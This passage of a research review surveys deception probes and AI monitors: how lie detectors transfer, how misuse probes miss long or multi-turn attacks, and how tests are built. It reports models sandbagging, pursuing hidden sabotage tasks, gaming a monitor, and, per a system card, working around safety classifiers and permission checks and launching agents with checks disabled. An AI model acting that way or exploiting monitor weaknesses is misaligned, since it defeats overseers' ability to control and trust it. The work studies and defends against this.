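| Honest | No | Deceptive |
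| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first reply nor the word "yes" predicts the label alone, so the probe has to detect whether the answer fits what happened earlier. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels, controlled for transcript length and message count, and limited each of the 28 example families to 8,000 rows.

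They run the probe once with "Yes" inserted after the follow-up question and once with "No", then subtract one score from the other. If a new context raises both scores equally, the difference does not change. Subtracting therefore removes the kind of shift that made a fixed threshold fail in the worked example with a new system prompt, but a context that affects the two answers differently will still cause errors.

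### Who wrote the training lies, and how many there are

A common explanation for poor transfer is that probes are trained on text the monitored model did not write (off-policy text) but have to detect lies the model generates (on-policy lies). Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues as evidence that training on off-policy text makes probes worse. One plausible reason is that this text contains replies the model would rarely give, so a probe can learn how surprising a reply is instead of whether it is a lie.

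Other results suggest that on-policy data are neither sufficient for transfer nor always necessary. Hopkins and colleagues trained their classifiers on on-policy lies and still saw little transfer. FIBS is entirely off-policy for almost all the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, but their probes transferred to on-policy runs of software agents. In the families with on-policy examples, the team added off-policy ones so that a probe could not use a text's origin as a clue.

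The agents worked on an ordinary task, and in some runs a prompt also told them to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes identified steps from the start of the side task onwards with an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, two collections of such scenarios. Steps before the agent began the side task counted as harmless, so a probe could not do well just by detecting the instruction in the prompt.

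The best text monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. Much of this sabotage was therefore visible in the transcript, unlike a lie that depends on a private belief. The team also used some information from the target when they set their 1% thresholds on the test data and asked a more specific follow-up question in BashArena, where general questions caused false alarms in the long episodes.

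More training data kept helping in SHADE-Arena, from 3,000 rows up to the full 153,000. The smaller samples drew equally from each of the 28 families, starting at about 107 rows per family, so the experiment measures the value of more examples per family but not of new families. Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, had gained little from training on more than 400 examples. The two projects used different detectors, follow-up questions and test tasks, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

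### A handful of real examples

After an incident, a developer may have a few confirmed lies and thousands of honest replies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra honest replies help in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, pairing the dishonest examples with either an equal number of honest ones or 340 honest ones. They gave the rare class more weight when training linear probes, so with 5 lies and 340 honest replies, each lie counts 68 times as much as an honest reply.

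With 1 to 10 lies, the extra honest replies raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 and the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.4 percentage points. These averages cover the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. With 50 to 150 lies, the gain in AUROC was only 0.007.

The training and test examples came from the same benchmark, so the gain is not evidence of transfer to an unseen kind of lie. The study tested only one shift, from spam emails to spam text messages. In that test, with 1 to 10 examples of spam, the additional harmless messages raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught by 3.1 percentage points.

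Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positive examples with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. A deception probe trained on synthetic lies could likewise learn the generator's style instead of deception.

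### Choosing components that transfer

Another approach keeps the same training examples but restricts the probe's input. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on sandbagging and on two stages of an insider-trading scenario: the model's first report of its trade, and its answer when asked to confirm what it had done.

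They averaged the layer 15 activations over each reply and standardised them. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, and kept the first 100 components, reducing each reply to 100 numbers. PCA doesn't use labels, so a component may reflect a topic, a tone, something related to lying or a mixture of these.

A probe that used all the activations had an AUROC of 0.874 on confirmations, 0.706 on reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled target data, using only the 100 components, reached 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. The components therefore contained the necessary information, but training on role-play did not produce a combination of them that transferred.

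Yoo and Skapars searched for a better combination by adding components one at a time. At each step they tried every remaining component, fitted the probe's weights on role-play, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target data. They stopped when no component raised AUROC by more than 0.001, then tested the result on target examples they had not used for selection.

This search selected an average of 15 components for reports, raising AUROC to 0.929, and 14 for sandbagging, raising it to 0.832. Selecting the same number of components by greatest variance did far worse on both. A role-play probe can transfer well if the right parts of the activations are excluded, but this search used target labels to choose those parts.

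Neither of two simple rules found them. Keeping the components that the original role-play probe weighted most heavily brought no clear improvement. Keeping those that mattered most to a probe trained on the target worked for reports but scored below chance on sandbagging, probably because a component's relation to lying can have opposite signs in role-play and sandbagging. Such a component separates lies from honest answers in both datasets, but weights fitted on role-play shift the probe's score in the wrong direction on sandbagging. A component transfers only if its relation to lying is similar in both environments, which is the condition behind invariance training.

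Yoo and Skapars then replaced the target labels with a language model's ratings. For each component, the model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two sets differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference should generalise. No component scored above 6. The researchers ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

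| Components used | Target labels | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by the language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target data | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target | To choose weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to the label-based choice on reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Neither result would be good enough for a monitor with a strict threshold. If the scores for lies and honest replies were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.881 would catch about 26% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.662 would catch about 4%.

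The study covers one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also did not remove the chosen components while the model was running, so they cannot say whether the model uses those components when it deceives.

### Directions from personas

A developer can also find promising directions without a dataset of labelled lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive personas, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact checker. Each persona answered the same ten questions about what to disclose. The researchers averaged the activations over each persona's answers and used PCA to find the main directions along which these averages differed.

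They then represented every reply in their datasets by its position along the first three components and trained an ordinary probe on those three numbers. With only three weights and a constant, the probe can learn little that is specific to one dataset. Across ten datasets of deception and sycophancy, this improved transfer for most pairs of training and test sets, but it sometimes reduced performance when both came from the same dataset. A second model, Llama 3 8B, gave broadly similar results.

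The method needs no target data, but it depends on the choice of personas. Al Zami and colleagues tried the difference between the average deceptive and the average honest persona as a detector on Llama 3.3 70B. On false denials of knowledge, it scored 0.148 at the layer their benchmark uses, rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The original deceptive personas controlled what they disclosed, but none pretended not to know something.

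Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles, four of which denied knowledge they had. On three of four models, the new direction at the middle layer transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. When the team excluded the denials of knowledge, the new direction did no better on Llama than a probe trained on all the other datasets together (0.915 versus 0.917). Adding randomly chosen, unrelated roles could produce gains as large as those from the new roles.

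The team checked whether the directions tracked the wording by comparing replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. On both Llama and Qwen, none of the three main persona directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions could.

Comparing questions the model can answer with questions it can't worked somewhat better. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. The team inserted the same denial after each question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations as a "knowledge direction". This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

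Mallen and Belrose (2023) had already found encouraging evidence for this idea. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still read the correct answer from the middle layers, even for questions harder than those in the training data. But these models were deliberately trained to give answers that differed from what they knew, and a model that becomes deceptive in another way may not keep its knowledge so separate from its output.

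Strict thresholds again gave weaker results than the rankings suggest. Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Features that the model uses

A feature may be more stable if it takes part in the computation that produces the model's answer. Researchers can test whether it does by changing an internal value and checking whether the answer changes as expected. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses such features to predict whether a model will answer correctly after changes such as added typos or a different language. Methods based on these features were significantly more robust than the alternatives, and one of them did best on eight of ten tasks.

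The study's settings were chosen on data from the training distribution, so the gains did not depend on labels from the target distribution. But the study did not test the method on lies. To detect deception with this method, researchers would first have to find internal variables that carry the decision to deceive, and that decision may work differently for different kinds of lie.

A direction's causal influence does not always match how well it transfers, either. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding truth directions to its activations while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's preference for correct answers on average, while the general direction lowered it. The effects were small and were tested only on factual questions. Still, a rule that kept only directions with a helpful causal effect would have discarded the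 general direction, even though it worked across kinds of truth.

### Which gains survive without target labels

The AUROCs below come from different models and tests, so only the change within a row is informative. For Kumar, the starting figure covers all eight styles and the final figure covers the unseen ones.

| Change | Test | Before | After | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More styles in training (Kumar, 27B model) | Unseen styles | 0.485 | 0.983 | None |
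| Forced wrong answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | Shared persona prompt | 0.885 | 0.976 | None |
| Components rated by a language model (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | None |
| Components rated by a language model (Yoo and Skapars) | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | None |
| Components chosen with target data (Yoo and Skapars) | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | To choose components |

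Among methods that used no target labels, changing the training data brought the largest gains when the researchers knew what would vary. Kumar knew that the style would change, and von Klinski and colleagues knew that obedience was confounding the probes. This knowledge partly replaced target labels. When the kind of lie changed, as in sandbagging, most of the possible improvement still required target labels.

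Restricting the features requires less foresight from the developer, but the gains are less dependable. Persona directions failed on one model family and tracked wording for some lies, and the language model's ratings helped much more on one target than on the other. The two approaches could be combined, since a probe limited to a few components can still train on styles and instructions that break known shortcuts. One component is probably too few, since in Kumar's tests a single direction scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with at least five dimensions recovered the signal.

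### The missing test of invariance training

No published study appears to have trained a deception probe with IRM, V-REx, group DRO or domain-adversarial training. Peyrard and colleagues used IRM to train a language model, and Grunenwald and colleagues applied it to frozen text features, but neither studied lie detection. Experiments that pool several kinds of lie use ordinary training, so their failures do not show that an invariance penalty would also fail.

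Ying and colleagues came closest with LEACE, a concept-erasure method that changes the activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen label from them. They removed the information about one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked on their own training domain and some other domains, but failed on the rest. This showed that different pairs of kinds of truth share different directions. The team was studying how the model represents truth and did not use erasure to build a better detector.

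To build a lie detector that transfers, a researcher could erase information about which dataset an example came from, instead of erasing the truth label. Domain-adversarial training, which has a similar aim, trains a second classifier to predict an example's environment and trains the features to make that prediction fail. *TruthPrInt* (2025) addresses the related task of detecting objects that a model has wrongly described in an image. It also tries to make environments look alike, by aligning activations from the training data with unlabelled activations from the target data.

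All these methods can remove a good lie feature when the share of lies differs between environments. Suppose a feature appears in every lie and no honest reply, and lies make up 50% of replies in environment A but 10% in environment B. The feature is then more common in A, which helps identify the environment, so a method that hides the environment will suppress it. IRM would keep it, because every reply with the feature is a lie in both environments. Balancing the labels within each training environment avoids the problem in the training data, but this isn't possible for unlabelled target data.

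**Environments.** A direct test could use eight kinds of on-policy lie from one model, each with 250 lies and 250 honest replies given under the same pressure. At least one kind should involve no instruction to lie, and in another, telling the truth should mean disobeying. Otherwise, a detector could rely on the instruction to lie or on disobedience, and these shortcuts would appear to work across all eight kinds. The researcher would train the detector on six kinds, choose its settings on a seventh and hold out the eighth for the final test. Rotating the roles gives 56 combinations.

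The six training environments would contain 3,000 replies, while a layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations. A probe on the full layer could therefore fit any labelling of those replies and bring the IRMv1 penalty close to zero. To prevent this, the researcher should reduce the activations to perhaps 50 components, calculated from the training environments alone, and use the same components for every method.

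**Baselines.** The main comparison is ERM on the pooled data, with its regularization tuned as carefully as the IRM penalty. The same splits could also be used to test V-REx, group DRO and erasure of the dataset's identity. Another control would be to run IRM with the replies randomly assigned to six environments. Random environments contain no information about which features are stable, so any improvement would come from the penalty acting as general regularization.

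**Penalty sweep.** Grunenwald and colleagues found useful penalty weights from 10 to 1,000, so a reasonable range to test would be 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The main result should use the weight that works best on the kind of lie reserved for tuning. The researcher should also report the result for the weight that turns out to work best on the target, to show how much performance is lost by not tuning on it.

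**A planted shortcut.** To check that IRM works at all, the researcher could add an irrelevant phrase to some of the replies. The phrase's presence would match the label in 90% of cases in some training environments and 70% in others, and the correlation would reverse in the test data. IRM should learn to ignore the phrase. Even if it does, six environments may be too few to deal with the natural shortcuts, because Rosenfeld and colleagues' result implies that six environments can rule out at most five dimensions of them.

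The results should include a separate AUROC for each held-out kind of lie, along with the detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance. With 250 lies and 250 honest replies, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gain of 0.03 on one kind would be weak evidence of improvement. A similar gain on most of the eight kinds would be much more convincing.

If IRM beat ERM with the real environments but not with the random ones, that would be good evidence for invariance training. If IRM stopped the probe from relying on the planted phrase but did no better than ERM on new lies, the two main explanations would be that the lies share no useful feature or that the training environments failed to reveal it. Training one more probe on all eight kinds of lie would help decide between them. If a single direction among the 50 components worked well on every kind, that would mean a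 shared feature exists and the six training environments were not enough for IRM to find it.

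## Evidence from deployed monitors

The best-documented probes in commercial use detect harmful requests from users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, rather than lies by the model. Some of what developers have learned from them should apply to lie detectors, because both kinds of probe have to reduce thousands of token scores to one verdict, using thresholds that someone set before seeing live traffic. But a harmful request is usually recognisable from its text, and many lies are not, so good results on harmful requests are weak evidence that a lie detector would do as well.

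### Short training prompts and long traffic

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 1,928 short requests for help with an attack, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. They left out long prompts because storing activations for up to a million tokens takes a lot of memory.

The team deliberately tested on data that differed from the training data. The ordinary traffic consisted of coding requests from a different Google product, while the team had set the thresholds on other kinds of request. The tests also included harmless questions about security, multi-turn conversations, and very long prompts, which the team made by placing a request before, after or in the middle of large amounts of public code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

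The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +5 on each token and all other tokens score −1, the average is +2 in a 200-token prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. This probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Its score is

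Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the output of a small network applied to the activations at token j, v turns it into a score, and q determines its weight. This delays the dilution but does not prevent it. If each harmful token in the example has 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the request has 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but only 1.6% in the long one. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks.

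Using only the highest-scoring token avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. One probe of this type missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a larger version flagged 82.14% of them.

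The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. A short harmful passage can fill a whole window however long the prompt is, while the averaging usually reduces the influence of a single odd token. The probe was trained without long prompts and missed 3.03% of long attacks.

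| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Sliding window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
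| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it largely hides the attention probe's failure on long prompts. The probe missed seven out of eight long attacks, yet its weighted error of 3.53% is slightly better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller prompted model.

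The test set of long attacks was also small. The team started with 2,147 attacks but removed those whose request also appeared in the short training data, which left 436. The reported percentages fit a test set of 231, of which the sliding-window probe would have missed seven. Sampling error alone would then allow a true miss rate between about 1.5% and 6%. That range is far below 87.88%, but it is too wide to clearly distinguish the probe from Flash.

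Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The developers could therefore handle the shift either by adding the missing environment to the training data or by designing the probe so that length mattered less. The second option builds in an invariance by hand, and it was possible only because they knew that length would change.

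Neither option solved the problem of multi-turn attacks. The sliding-window probe missed about a quarter of them, and an intention that emerges gradually may not be visible in any ten consecutive tokens. On public classification tasks with no shift between training and test data, the ordinary attention probe did at least as well as the sliding-window probe.

Kramár and colleagues also tested how much the random starting point of training (the seed) matters. They trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the median gain was only 0.3 points. Replacing the averaging probe with the best design lowered the error by nearly 4 points. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had chosen, so validation data more like the test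 data might have helped them choose a better seed.

An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, produced about 2,500 more designs. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the sliding-window probe's. But the search used feedback from some long prompts, so its result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short prompts to long ones.

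Every detector in the study remained vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini, but the error rates above come from prepared tests, not the live system.

### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

A cascade runs a detector that uses little compute on all traffic and one that uses more on only part of it. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their probe. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A prompted language model classifies the rest.

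With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt had a lower error than Flash. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

The gain depends on which prompts go to Flash. If 8% of prompts went to Flash at random, the expected error would be 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. A cascade can do better than either part alone if the probe's mistakes are concentrated on prompts where its score is uncertain and Flash gets many of those cases right.

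The size of this improvement is uncertain because the 95% intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. The team also drew the final curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

A lie detector could use the same design, but the second stage would help less with lies that leave no evidence in the text. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a strong judge was barely better than chance on a model that did not write out its reasoning. Sending uncertain cases to that judge would have used more compute and resolved few of them.

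*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade in which every stage reads activations. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, then adds terms that multiply pairs of activations, then larger groups, stopping once the estimated probability of harm is low or high enough to classify the prompt. On a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the cascade performed about as well as evaluating all the terms every time, with little more computation than the linear probe alone. The method could suit lies that are detectable only in the activations, but it was tested on harmful prompts and not in a deployed product.

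### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic's first system used separate language models to check prompts and replies for information about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. It also increased computation by 23.7%, according to *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

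Researchers turned to probes to reduce the compute needed for monitoring. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They found that averaging over a long prompt obscured the dangerous part. Two changes helped by similar amounts. One was to take the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. The other was to add a question about harmful content to the end of the prompt and read the activations there, much as the Did-You-Lie probe does for lies. The added question required more compute because the model had to process it.

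In the same study, a classifier made by retraining only the last layer of a large model had clearly higher loss on data like its training data than smaller, fully trained models that did equally well on the new test data. Choosing a detector by its loss on familiar data would therefore have undervalued this classifier. Using either it or the moving-average probe as a first stage before the best classifier cut the compute needed by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

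*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that followed. The system's probe reads activations from all layers of the model and scores the conversation while the model is still writing. This creates a labelling problem, because each label applies to the exchange as a whole, and a harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening.

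To solve this, training first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token has little effect. It then weights each position in proportion to exp(score), so that the positions the probe rates as most harmful dominate the loss. As a result, the probe is penalised very little for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. The same problem arises when one sentence of a deceptive reply is false and the rest is true, so the method could be worth trying on lies.

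When the probe's score for an exchange crosses a threshold, the finished system sends the exchange to a fine-tuned classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than a second text classifier's did, which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier worked well.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored real conversations but took no action on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

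| System | Computing cost relative to the first design | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

False alarms cannot exceed 0.05% of the traffic, since that is the share the system flagged. The flag rate does not show how many of the 500 flagged exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful ones the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues measured misses separately, on conversations by people trying to defeat the safeguards, who may not behave like ordinary users. The reduction in refusals is also smaller than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer measurements.

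The table also includes a rare test of thresholds on live traffic. The team set thresholds so that each of the first two systems refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. With the same thresholds, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. Detectors with the same false alarm rate on public data can therefore differ by about a factor of two in use. Both rates were below the 0.1% target here, but a different mix of traffic could raise them above it. For example, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

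### The same probe on different servers

Rounding can also shift a deployed probe's inputs, even when users' behaviour stays the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on how many requests it handles at once (the batch size). The result also depends on the number format, since 16-bit formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

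In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then ran each probe with other batch sizes and formats. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

Verdicts on generated text were less stable. By the 20th generated token, 2.8% of them differed between two runs. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the sampled tokens matched. Text can diverge when two next tokens are almost equally likely and rounding decides which one the model continues from. In one common 16-bit format, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases by token 20. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

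Most of the switched verdicts don't show up in overall accuracy, which changed by an average of only 0.31 points at token 20 because about as many verdicts went in one direction as in the other. The ranking hardly changed either. But an investigator who reruns a flagged conversation may get a different reply, and so a different verdict, even if the probe is working correctly. Saving the original reply and recalculating its activations avoids this problem.

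One combination, Gemma 3 4B in a 16-bit format with a narrower range, failed outright. The model's activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent and became invalid in three of the four layers examined. A monitor should check for invalid activations before it scores anything.

Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam in batches of at most 16 requests. Lie detectors often have to separate classes that differ less, and at much stricter thresholds, so more of their scores could be close enough to the threshold for rounding to change the verdict.

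### What system cards disclose about deception

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which gives the results of safety tests on the models, also includes findings from monitoring the model's use inside the company. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own.

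The monitoring found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception, which is reassuring only to the extent that it would have caught them. According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic also runs probes in many of its products to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in material that an agent reads. In one set of coding tests, the probes reduced the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. In tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 0.07% with or without them. These probes inspect the model's inputs and do not assess whether its statements are honest. The newer Fable 5.2 has cybersecurity and biology safeguards,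 but these guard against misuse by users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's papers on production probes contain no field data on lie detection. A developer cannot learn from them what share of a model's lies a probe would catch in live use, or how often it would flag an honest reply. Estimates of both still depend on tests that researchers have built.

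Anthropic reads its models' internals in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the November card for Mythos 5.2 used such readings on transcripts from automated behavioural audits. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Audits and live use could therefore be different environments for a lie detector even when the prompts look the same, and a threshold set in one might not work in the other.

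## How to test whether a detector will hold up

Researchers found most of the failures described so far only when they tested a detector on data unlike its training data. Developers can look for such failures before release. The table lists the steps in order, with the error each one prevents.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Check what the labels mean | Counting a reflex or a piece of fiction as a lie |
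| 2. Hold out whole lie types, prompt families and models | Mistaking familiarity with the data for an ability to detect lies |
| 3. Tune on environments kept apart from the final test | Choosing settings that happen to suit the test |
| 4. Look for cues that reveal the label | Crediting the detector for a shortcut |
| 5. Run simpler detectors and a probe trained on the target | Misjudging what the detector adds, or why it fails |
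| 6. Fix the threshold, then report every environment | Hiding a failure behind an average |
| 7. Keep testing after release | Relying on results that no longer apply |

### Checking the labels

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet test a detector of strategic deception because they lack confidently labelled examples, and other behaviour can easily pass for strategic deception. Without those examples, they argue, nobody can find out whether a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones, though they do not claim that it must fail.

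Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make them believe anything. It is harder to classify the behaviour of a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model began describing the other applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that training rewarded. To tell them apart, researchers can change what the audience knows and see whether the behaviour changes too. A habit may continue regardless, just as a dog that whines at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before may keep whining when its owner is plainly sceptical.

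The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline, then gave a false assurance. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knows it is fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers. It seldom named them for prompts from real applications.

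A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the system prompt said Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. When the prompt instead said to pretend to be Qwen, Gemini called itself Gemini again once it was told to stop role-playing. The first prompt may therefore have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false claim was honest.

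Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and find that none is sufficient alone:

- Researchers can test for statements the model believes to be false, without asking about its intent. They still have to establish the belief, and decide whether fiction counts.
- They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works when the reasoning states an intention to deceive, but labels all unspoken deception as honest.
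- They can train a belief into a model organism, but must then verify that the model holds it, as Cooney and colleagues tried to do.
- They can study agents, whose actions may contradict their words. Behaviour in realistic tasks usually has more possible explanations, however.

Another proposed test uses games in which lying helps a player win. If two equally capable models play and only one has a lie detector, a useful detector should help that model win more than half the games. Nobody has to label individual statements. The detector might only learn which role tends to lie, so the test should cover several games.

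*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes how about 25 researchers discussed the same problem in February 2026. The group working on datasets gave its highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and the other team tries to catch the model, and may interrogate it. The group rated simple transcripts of instructed deception among its lower ideas.

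A practical minimum for testing a lie detector is to establish what the model believes before applying pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in ten out of ten neutral runs. They then added a hint that made it switch answers, and removed replies that mentioned the hint's source. The neutral runs rule out most guesses, but the hint may have persuaded the model rather than made it lie. Tasks that depend on the answer without asking for it, like those used to verify model organisms, could help check whether the model's belief changed.

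The label should also cover everything the reply asserts. In another MASK example, a church's assistant admits that the staff know about a rodent problem but invents details about where the rodents are. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the assistant denied that the staff knew. A detector that correctly flagged the invented details would be scored as giving a false positive.

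### Splitting by environment

If researchers split transcripts at random, near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets. Goyal and colleagues had 6 to 12 transcripts for each factual statement, so they put all the transcripts for a given statement in the same set. This prevents a detector from succeeding by memorizing statements, but both sets still contain the same type of lie.

Overlap between training and test data does not always inflate the result. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines detectors of rule violations. In its data, 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data, and removing those cases left AUROC at about 0.96. AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731 in one of the 19 domains where the comparison was possible, but only 31 cases remained in that domain.

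Holding out entire datasets is a harder test. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for the intent behind a prompt by holding out each of 29 datasets in turn. The best probe's AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data but averaged 0.918 on the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, which AUROC requires. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across random splits. The small error bars from ordinary cross-validation are therefore almost no guide to how a probe will do on a new dataset.

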